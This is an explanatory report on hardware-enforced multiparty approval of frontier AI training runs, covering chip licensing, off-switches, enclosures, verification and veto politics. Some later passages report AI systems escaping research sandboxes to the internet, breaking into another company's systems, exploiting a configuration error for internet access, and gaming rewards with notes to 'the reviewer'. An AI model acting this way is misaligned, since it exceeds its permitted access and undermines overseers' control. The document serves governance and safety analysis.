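The choice of m involves a trade-off between blocking safe runs and allowing dangerous ones. Suppose each of five signatories approves a safe run with probability 0.9 and wrongly approves a dangerous one with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, a unanimous rule lets a safe run through with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and a dangerous one with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. For the other rules, one adds up the probabilities of every combination with enough approvals:

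| Signatures required | Safe runs that go ahead | Dangerous runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67% |

Unanimity blocks two in five safe runs. Requiring four signatures looks like a good compromise, because it permits most safe runs and stops more than 99% of dangerous ones. The right choice depends on how bad it is to block a safe run and how bad it is to allow a dangerous one. A party that expects a catastrophe from a single dangerous run may well prefer unanimity.

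The figures for dangerous runs are probably far too low, because the signatories wouldn't decide independently. They would read the same description from the same developer and perhaps rely on the same safety tests. If those tests missed a danger, all five signatories would miss it. Each might also check less carefully because four others were also checking.

Unanimity offers much less protection if the signatories tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one dangerous run out of ten, the evidence is so misleading that everyone approves. In the other nine, each signatory independently approves with probability 1/9. Each still approves 20% of dangerous runs overall, but now 10.0% of them pass under unanimity and 11.0% under 3-of-5. Unanimity therefore passes about 300 times as many dangerous runs as the table suggests, and only slightly fewer than a simple majority, while still letting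 any signatory block a safe run.

Adding signatories helps only if they bring different information. Five governments that rely on one testing company may offer little more protection than one. An auditor that runs its own tests could add more protection than several more signatures.

Repeated requests are another problem. If a refused developer could submit the same dangerous run ten times, and the signatories judged it afresh each time, a 3-of-5 rule would have about a 45% chance of approving it at least once. Signatories should at least see earlier refusals.

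### What nobody has built yet

Ansari found in April 2026 that no prototype of a multiparty start switch existed, and gave the idea his lowest rating, "speculative". No demonstration seems to have appeared in the research literature since.

A programmer could make an existing cluster wait for five signatures fairly quickly, but an operator who controls the software could remove the check just as quickly. A convincing prototype would need chips that enforce the rule against their owner's wishes and can tell which jobs belong to one run. To identify those jobs, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that it would take about 20 person-years to create a language for describing AI workloads and a system for checking the descriptions, plus about four for tools that translate existing programs into that language.

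One of the four open questions Ansari lists is how to manage the keys. If all five keys were required, losing one would block every large run until the chips accepted a replacement. Requiring any three of the five would let runs continue after two keys were lost, but a thief would need to steal three keys instead of five.

The parties would also need a rule for signatories that don't respond. If one of the five never answers, a unanimity rule blocks every run, but a 3-of-5 rule still lets through 95% of safe runs under the table's assumptions. The chips could treat silence as approval after a deadline, but they would need proof that the request had reached the missing party, since the developer has no reason to be honest about whether it had. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses extending the lifetime of chips' old rules when governments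 can't agree on new ones, but a new training run has no old permission to extend.

The third question, how to choose the signatories, is mostly political. It also has a technical side, because whoever can change the list of keys on the chips can change who has a veto. Changing the list would have to require at least as many signatures as approving a run. Otherwise, a group too small to approve a run could replace the signatories who refused.

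Nearly all of the delay from approvals would come from people reviewing the request, since checking signatures takes a fraction of a second. A developer could ask for approval while its chips were busy with other work, so a two-week review need not leave them idle. Changes in the middle of a run are more of a problem, because thousands of chips may sit idle if a bug fix needs new signatures.

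## Enforcing the rules inside the chip

A chip that requires signatures or limits its own connections is useful only if its owner can't disable the restriction. In both proposals, the party with the most reason to disable it has the hardware in its own building.

An owner can block a stop signal by disconnecting the chip, so designers prefer an operating licence that expires unless it is renewed. To keep the chip running without approval, the owner would have to forge the signature on a renewal. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

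The drawback is that honest owners must keep renewing, and their chips also stop if the licensing service breaks down. The length of the licence matters. With a three-month licence, a developer could finish the month-long run in the earlier example before the chips stopped. A licence of a few hours would interrupt the run quickly, but would also halt any data centre that lost its connection for an afternoon. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

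### Licences through firmware

The quickest way to add licences is to change the firmware on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design for this, called offline licensing. The design builds on two reports from January 2024, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND and *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

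The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100. The chip uses it as follows:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity and a higher serial number than any it has used before.
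3. It records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It works normally while the allowance runs down.
5. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute anything.

Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure how long the chip has been in use, but they don't show what the chip is doing. This design can turn a chip on or off, but it can't allow small jobs while holding back a large training run, and it doesn't limit the chip's connections.

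The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, a feature called secure boot. It must also reject older signed versions, which lack the licence check. Finally, it needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 lists secure boot and protection against older firmware. Petrie infers that the chip also has protected memory, since it must keep a record of the oldest firmware version it will accept.

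It is unclear how much of this memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used up one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. The chip could instead request each licence with a new random number, as with a start switch, but then it would have to exchange messages with the regulator every time.

Owners could also save up licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing more. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving a signed report from each chip showing that it had used its old ones.

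According to Ansari, RAND's version would slow a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its computing performance rather than halt it completely. The 25,000 H100s that could train GPT-4 in a month would then need more than eight years. Ansari notes that this resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already uses licences to unlock features of Intel's processors.

In 2024 Petrie thought that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that chips could have the firmware within a year. He thought the change was probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise a type of job. But in May 2025 O'Gara and colleagues still described offline licensing as something for the future.

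Petrie concedes that licences enforced only by firmware are vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware. He argues that these attacks may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles may be enough against a smuggler but are weak protection against a government.

### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing relies on checks in a few places, while Petrie's 2025 design spreads them over the whole chip. It adds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each controlling a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

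Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates its own nonce and waits for a licence signed for that nonce. A valid licence raises the allowance, and every operation lowers it. If the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

An attacker would have to get around most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic those blocks control, then do the same on the next chip. This favors the defender more than the usual security problem, in which a single successful attack is enough.

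The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, though their share of the chip's area could differ somewhat.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight limit, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such circuits against attack takes extra space, power and design work. He is probably right, but the chip has room for larger blocks. If each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use 2.5% of the chip's transistors, and 2,000 would use 0.5%.

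The volume of messages is more of a nuisance. Each block's nonce is 16 bytes long, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes at each renewal, and a cluster of 25,000 such chips would send 400 megabytes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the cluster would send 4 gigabytes. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and Petrie acknowledges that their owners may worry that secrets could be leaked through the nonces.

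The manufacturer would build the regulator's public key into the circuits. The chip would then hold no secret key to steal, but nobody could replace the public key after manufacture. A thief with the matching private key could license every chip with that public key, and if the regulator lost the private key, those chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and m-of-n approval. For a start switch, a fixed key also strengthens the case for threshold signatures, since the signatories could change without changing the chip.

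Petrie would also put several kinds of block on each chip, in case one kind had a hidden flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. For each monthly licence, the block picks 50 of these bits at random, and the licence must contain them. Even after 100 licences, at least half of the bits would still be secret.

So far this is only a design. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and faulty blocks could stop a customer from using a chip legitimately. Petrie leaves licences for particular jobs to future work. The blocks would make a missing licence very hard to ignore, but a start switch would still need some other way to determine which jobs require one.

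### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

That decision requires something more like a small computer. In the flexHEG design, this is the guarantee processor, which shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. It would keep the log of FLOP described earlier, check signatures, and block jobs that break the rules.

The same processor could apply a compute cap, because it controls the keys for the chip's encrypted links. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how chips would form a cluster:

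1. The operator declares which chips need to exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the chips on its list.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed certificate and those chips' public keys. It can also limit the speed or duration of the connection.
4. The processor creates a new key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to the approved chips.

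The authority could enforce a cap by refusing plans for clusters above a certain size. It could then change the cap by changing its policy, without changing the hardware.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to combine the cap with shared control. The chips would stop working unless they received a firmware update, signed by a quorum of parties, every three months or so. But an owner who objected to new rules could always return to a permanently approved version that limited only cluster size. This would protect owners against misuse of the update process, because their chips would always work in small groups. It would also give every chip a minimum restriction that its owner couldn't remove.

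*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and perhaps less with dedicated circuits. The estimate is rough and doesn't include delays.

Companies could add some of this enforcement to existing servers by replacing the network cards. The new cards would handle traffic between servers but not the NVLink traffic inside a pod. This suits a compute cap, which doesn't restrict traffic inside the pod. Amazon already uses network cards of its own design as a security boundary. The new cards would also need a sealed enclosure to keep the owner from swapping them out.

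Enclosures come in two main types. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect interference, then automatically erases the chip's secret keys and perhaps disables the chip permanently. The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the machine.

A permanent response makes false alarms expensive. If one chip in a thousand set off a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 working chips a year.

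The enclosure could surround a single chip, a rack or a whole building. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but repairs become a problem. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing within a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about a 97% chance of at least one failure. The manufacturer could include spare chips so that nobody had to open the rack. The enclosure must also let heat out, and some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts each.

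As of April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines were selling four secure enclosures with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification scheme for cryptographic hardware, but nobody had adapted such an enclosure to a data-centre AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in 2024 that work was under way on a prototype of the flexHEG design, made from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but it wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements.

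### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip whose licence has lapsed could be slowed rather than stopped. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes controls that slow a chip by degrees while it is running. They restrict its on-chip memory, for example by making part of the cache unavailable or delaying its responses. The cache holds data that the chip will soon need again.

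They tested the controls in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 running parts of language models. Cutting the available cache to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% when the model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing an answer. Delaying the cache's responses showed the opposite pattern. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

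These results are for inference, so they don't show how much the controls would slow training. Training processes many tokens at once, much like reading a prompt, so reducing the cache would probably slow it too. But even an 80% reduction in training speed would only stretch a one-month run to five months, and a developer could make up for it by using five times as many chips. RAND's fallback to 1% would come much closer to stopping training.

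Throttling is more useful as a warning or a temporary measure. If a signatory were late with a renewal, the chips could drop to half speed for a week before stopping, which would make an honest delay less disruptive. Ma and colleagues do not specify what should trigger the slowdown. An owner could try to block a signal from an outside authority, so the trigger for a start switch should again be the lapse of a licence.

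### What existing chips have and lack

Many of the parts already exist. CNAS points out that iPhones use security features in the chip to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses similar features to check remotely that chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. The H100 has secure boot and secret keys that Nvidia fixes in the chip at manufacture. It can produce an attestation, a signed report on its own state that another machine can check. It also has counters for FLOP, memory use, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe.

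Nvidia designed the H100's security features largely to protect cloud customers' data, whereas a licence has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who may open the machine. According to Ansari, the RAND report found that the H100's features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. The counters are even weaker, because engineers built them to find faults and firmware can access them. Ansari considers the counters suitable for domestic regulation where the companies cooperate.

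Confidential computing must also work across a whole cluster to support claims about a frontier training run. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia had an early version in April 2025 that worked within a single server. Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would offer broader support. Ansari's April 2026 review still describes the technology as limited to single chips, but it relies on the 2025 account and may be out of date.

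Even with complete support, confidential computing lets a developer prove which program ran on a set of chips but doesn't stop the developer from running a different program and offering no proof. Both the cap and the start switch need chips that block such a program.

### Development time and chips already sold

CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers expect wide deployment to take about four more years. If the companies began in October 2026, the hardware would be ready between April 2028 and October 2030, and in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

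*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar range by a different method. It estimates that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using data from Epoch AI, it adds 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. It also sets a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build many data centres between 2025 and 2030. New chip designs will miss that date unless manufacturers have made far more progress than they have published.

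Old chips lose importance quickly because companies buy so many new ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip contained the restriction, chips without it would provide about 4% of that computing power after four years.

That would still be a lot of computing power in absolute terms. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the site could repeat GPT-4's training in about a day. New hardware could therefore control the largest runs of the 2030s, but it couldn't enforce a fixed limit such as 10^25 FLOP while so many older chips remained in use.

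A firmware update could add licensing to some of these chips. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or make future chip purchases or the warranty depend on it. Each chip could then attest that it had the new firmware and could no longer load the old version. This might work for large cloud companies, which need new chips and support from Nvidia. Someone with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and would presumably not install the update.

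Replacing network cards and sealing racks could extend enforcement to other chips, but only with access to the building. For the rest, a government would have to rely on registries and inspections until the chips became obsolete. Checking equipment inside data centres may be quicker than changing the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would use purpose-built devices and a data centre that all sides had verified. It could expose a forbidden training run, but wouldn't by itself prevent one.

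### Companies, criminal groups and states

Ansari asks which attackers the hardware must withstand. It makes little sense to ask whether a chip is tamper-proof in general, because researchers and attackers have repeatedly broken commercial secure hardware.

A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in the software and firmware. Existing techniques such as secure boot can deal with most of these if manufacturers apply them properly. The company also risks its staff reporting the evasion, which could cost it its business.

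A criminal group or another well-funded private organisation might tamper with the chips themselves, so the hardware needs to make cheating cost more than it is worth. Petrie designs mainly against a secret $1 billion project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, which could spend up to $100,000 per chip. The protection would fail if the project spent most of its money finding a method that was then cheap to repeat, so the cost of unlocking each additional chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that cost is difficult to estimate for the best current enclosures.

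Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state with specialised laboratories. Ansari considers secret changes during design or manufacture a greater danger, because they could affect every chip. To find them, auditors would need to inspect the designs and take apart a sample of finished chips.

The earliest flexHEG proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Ansari considers this unnecessary. Against a state, he would settle for tamper-evident hardware combined with inspections. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop it from doing so.

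Sampling makes this approach fairly practical for large clusters. Suppose a state has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random and can always recognise tampering, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to pick about 600 for the same chance.

A compute cap is harder to protect this way, because one compromised chip in each pod of 256 might be enough to defeat it. That is 0.4% of the chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 770 for the same 95% chance of finding a compromised one. They would also need a reliable registry of chips, since they can't sample chips they don't know about.

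Ansari's argument is persuasive where a state wants to appear to comply and inspectors visit often. It is less persuasive for a start switch, which is supposed to prevent a run. If a dangerous run takes a month and inspectors come once a year, they may find the evidence long after the model is finished. A state that has openly withdrawn from an agreement may not care about leaving evidence.

For that case, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can use it, but concludes that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Until better ones exist, a start switch could delay a determined government and make cheating more expensive, but rival governments could not count on the chips to prevent it.

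## What the approving parties would decide, and the power of a veto

Before a training run starts, the parties that hold a veto would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Sastry and colleagues note that these parties need to know the relevant features of the run, but don't list those features. The developer's description of the run, together with test results from its earlier models, could cover these:

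| What signatories could examine | What they could learn from it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Roughly how well the model will predict text | Which particular abilities it will have |
| Training data | Whether it includes, say, virology papers or records of cyberattacks | How well the model will use them |
| Training method | Whether any task obviously rewards cheating | Flaws that the developer has missed too |
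| Safeguards | Whether the model can reach the internet, and who monitors it | Whether a more capable model could get past them |
| Tests of earlier models | Dangerous abilities and habits that the new model may share | Abilities that only the new model will have |

Developers can predict a model's average performance well from its planned compute. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, its engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also predicted how often it would solve certain programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

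A signatory would care less about the model's loss than about whether the model could, for example, break into a hospital's computers. Developers still answer such questions by testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company decided that Astra, its flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI could not have settled the question from a training plan. It suspected in early August that Astra had reached this level and confirmed it by 1 September, after experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

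A model's bad habits are no easier to predict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated monitors. Those reviewers worked for the company and had full access, so an outside signatory with a few weeks to read the plan would probably miss more.

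Signatories deciding whether to veto a training run can therefore be well informed about containment but not about the model's abilities. They could ask whether the safeguards would hold if the model turned out much more capable than expected, and they could demand a test. OpenAI ran such a test in September 2026, using teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. A signatory who saw that result would have had good reason to refuse until the company fixed the flaws.

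### Approval at checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a run. The signatories could approve training up to a certain number of FLOP, test the checkpoint at that point, and then decide whether the run may continue.

Suppose they did this for the earlier example of 25,000 H100s and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a first review at 10^24 FLOP and another at each doubling. The five reviews would come after about 1.6, 3, 6, 12 and 25 days of training. If each took three days and the chips sat idle, the month-long run would take about six and a half weeks. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the idle time would cost $18 million. The developer could keep training during a review under a permission that lapses after a few days, but then the model would keep changing while the signatories tested it.

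Checkpoints can catch problems like one that Anthropic staff noticed in February 2026. During reinforcement learning, the model Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behavior, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks. Under a start switch, the changed tasks would have needed new signatures.

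Checkpoint reviews also have weaknesses. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a half-trained model may become much more capable with further training or better tools. The model can also do harm between reviews. Once a checkpoint exists, someone can steal it, so the start switch loses part of its advantage over a shutdown.

OpenAI has moved towards reviewing models in stages. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),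 a model had to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release.

A veto that depends on what a model can do is better exercised at checkpoints during training. Approval before the run starts is still worth having for the run's size and containment, which signatories can check in advance.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

To judge a run, signatories would need information that developers guard closely. Sastry and colleagues point out that even the amount of compute behind a model helps competitors and rival countries estimate the cost of copying it. Companies keep some details secret even internally. A leak could also make developers trust each other less and race harder. Government data centres, especially military ones, are even more sensitive.

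Negotiations over access are difficult even between a company and auditors it has chosen. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. They can see some checkpoints, source code and training data, but the blogger thezvi quotes several restrictions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. If the signatories included a rival government, the developer's own government would presumably insist on much tighter limits.

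Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a possible remedy. Such a proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A classic example uses a map that the prover claims to have coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match:

1. The prover covers every region, so that the colours are hidden but can no longer change.
2. The verifier picks one border at random.
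3. The prover uncovers the two regions beside it, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.
4. The prover covers the map again, swaps the colours at random (all red regions might become blue, for example), and repeats the process.

Someone who can't colour the map will eventually get caught, because at least one border must be wrong. An honest prover reveals nothing, because the verifier sees only two different colours, shuffled each time. Mathematicians have shown that any claim with a proof that a computer can quickly check can be turned into such a map. Modern systems use more efficient methods, but the work they require still grows with the size of the calculation, and a large training run is among the largest calculations anyone performs.

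A developer could prove simple claims about a plan with little computation. For example, it could commit to secret figures for the number of weights and tokens, then prove in a fraction of a second that six times their product is below 10^26 FLOP. This proof would only cover the figures the developer wrote down, so the chips would still have to enforce them.

A developer could also prove that its training data doesn't include a particular banned file. It would arrange the data in a tree in which each file's hash determines its place, then prove that the banned file's place is empty. The proof takes a few hundred hash calculations, however large the dataset. But changing one character of a file changes its hash, and so its place in the tree, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-copy.

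Claims about what a model does take much longer to prove. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed one input. At that rate, proving the results of a safety test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine, which is tolerable for an earlier, small model.

Proving that a developer trained a model as declared is far beyond current methods. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images. An H100 could do the arithmetic for such a step in well under a thousandth of a second. If proving takes a million times as long as training, proving a month-long run would take more than 80,000 years on the same amount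 of hardware. Better methods and chips will reduce that figure, but no published work seems close to proving a frontier run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more practical substitute. Inspectors would repeat parts of a declared run in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak the data. As with sampling chips, repeating 300 random steps would very probably expose a developer that had falsified 1% of the run's steps. Inspectors can repeat only steps that have already happened, so the method suits checkpoints better than a first approval. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, call the trusted data centre "a tall order" and judge that most of the methods they review need years of research.

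All of these techniques need a precise claim, such as "fewer than 10^26 FLOP". Nobody can state exactly what "this model will be safe" means. Signatories would therefore still have to judge safety themselves, even if cryptography protected the secrets behind the facts they rely on.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the best-known argument for sharing this judgement with outsiders, even if they know less than the developer. One of its examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Each must decide whether to publish, and all want to do what is best for the world. If any one publishes, the information is out, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing.

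The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose a training run would do harm, with a value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly concludes that the run is beneficial 16% of the time. If developers decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. If the five averaged their estimates instead, they would go ahead only 1.3% of the time.

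The argument assumes that people's errors are independent and that they want the same thing. AI developers' errors, like the signatories', probably overlap, so adding developers raises the risk by less than it would if their errors were independent. Developers also don't want the same thing, because each keeps most of the profit from its own risky run but shares the harm with everyone else. A developer may therefore go ahead even if its estimate of the risk is perfect. This incentive is a stronger reason to require outside consent than the curse itself.

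The curse also applies to vetoes. If a run would do good, with a value of +1, and any of five parties can block it, the most pessimistic party decides for all. By the same arithmetic, 58% of such runs would be blocked. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg want people in this position to give weight to the group's view, for instance by talking to one another first or by accepting a shared procedure. They don't recommend giving everyone a veto, and their argument supports joint decisions in general rather than unanimity in particular.

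### Vetocracy and the sale of consent

Sastry and colleagues raise the opposite worry about their own proposal, that it could lead to what the political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a "vetocracy", a system in which so many groups can block decisions that little gets done. They add that vetoes can even defeat their own purpose, and cite John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), which covers permits for American chip factories. VerWey found that the average time to build such a factory rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Permits were only one possible cause, since the factories had also become more complex.

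A veto over training runs could block safety research, some of which needs large models. A nervous signatory has little to gain from approving such a run, because everyone will see who approved it if it goes badly, whereas nobody can point to the treatments or discoveries lost when a good run is blocked.

A signatory with a veto can also demand something in return for its consent. A government could ask for money, chips, access to the model, or a concession on trade. Suppose a run is worth $500 million to a developer, and each of five signatories demands $150 million. The demands total $750 million, so the run fails, although every signatory might have settled for less. A rule that lets a run go ahead without one of the signatories weakens each one's bargaining position, because the developer can turn to the others. Outsiders may also pay a signatory to use its veto. In the Polish–Lithuanian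 Commonwealth, any member of parliament could end a session by objecting, and foreign powers paid members to do so.

Some bargaining may be desirable, because a country that bears part of the risk from a model has a fair claim to some of the benefit. A veto is one of the few ways it could press that claim. But a signatory that trades its consent for benefits is no longer judging whether the training run is safe.

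### Limits on the veto-holders

Sastry and colleagues recognise that the switch could spread power or concentrate it. A developer could no longer act alone, but each party with a veto would gain great power over an increasingly important technology. They warn that companies may try to capture the regulators, and that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent. The approving parties would also collect every large developer's plans in one place, which would attract spies.

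This power could grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A fixed threshold that covers three runs in its first year could cover dozens a few years later, because developers use more compute every year. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such controls periodically and using them only where acting in advance is justified. For a start switch, that probably means a threshold that expires unless governments renew it.

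The usual reply to worries about veto power is that the group's makeup can limit it. A group of one regulator, one independent auditor and one international body is harder to capture than three agencies of the same government. Members could serve fixed terms, give written reasons for refusing, and stay out of decisions about their own country's competitors. These rules help more against visible abuse, such as a refusal with no plausible reason, than against a signatory that always finds a technical objection.

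A right of appeal would go further, but if a court overturned a refusal, the chips would still lack a signature. Either the court would have to compel the signatory to sign, or an appeals body would need a key that could replace the missing one. A domestic court could probably compel a signature, but no court can force China or the United States to sign. Rival governments might agree to an appeals body with its own key, but then neither would have a real veto, and the veto may have been why they joined.

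The appeals process should cover approvals as well as refusals, since a scientist or a neighbouring country may have evidence that the signatories wrongly approved a run. For such an appeal to work, there must be a way to suspend the permission, which is easier if permissions last only a short time.

### The comparison with nuclear locks

Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. The early purpose of these devices differed from that of a start switch. In June 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered them for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe, for both American and allied forces. Many of these weapons were on allied bases, and Washington wanted to be sure nobody could use one without its permission.

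The locks therefore strengthened a single chain of command. Two people may have to handle a code together, which protects against theft or a rogue officer, but their job is to carry out a valid order from the president. Neither has the right to veto an order they think unwise. A signatory to a training run, by contrast, would be there to judge whether the run was wise.

A closer precedent is the Thor missile, which Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963. A launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American officer, so either government could prevent it. But the two countries were close allies, and both officers were at the launch site. The United States and the Soviet Union never gave each other a veto over the use of their weapons. Their arms treaties relied on counting and inspection instead.

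Refusal would also have different consequences for a training cluster than for a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon is normally locked, and governments hope it stays that way. A locked training cluster loses money while it sits idle, so the approving parties would face constant pressure to approve. Nuclear locks show that engineers can make a machine wait for codes that its holder doesn't have, but they offer little evidence that rivals can share control of such a machine.

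### Who holds the switch in 2026

For now, each developer decides for itself. Under OpenAI's standing rules (the *Preparedness Framework*), a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's leaders used this power several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its own new security requirements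 in place.

A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outside signatory could have insisted on that check before the restart.

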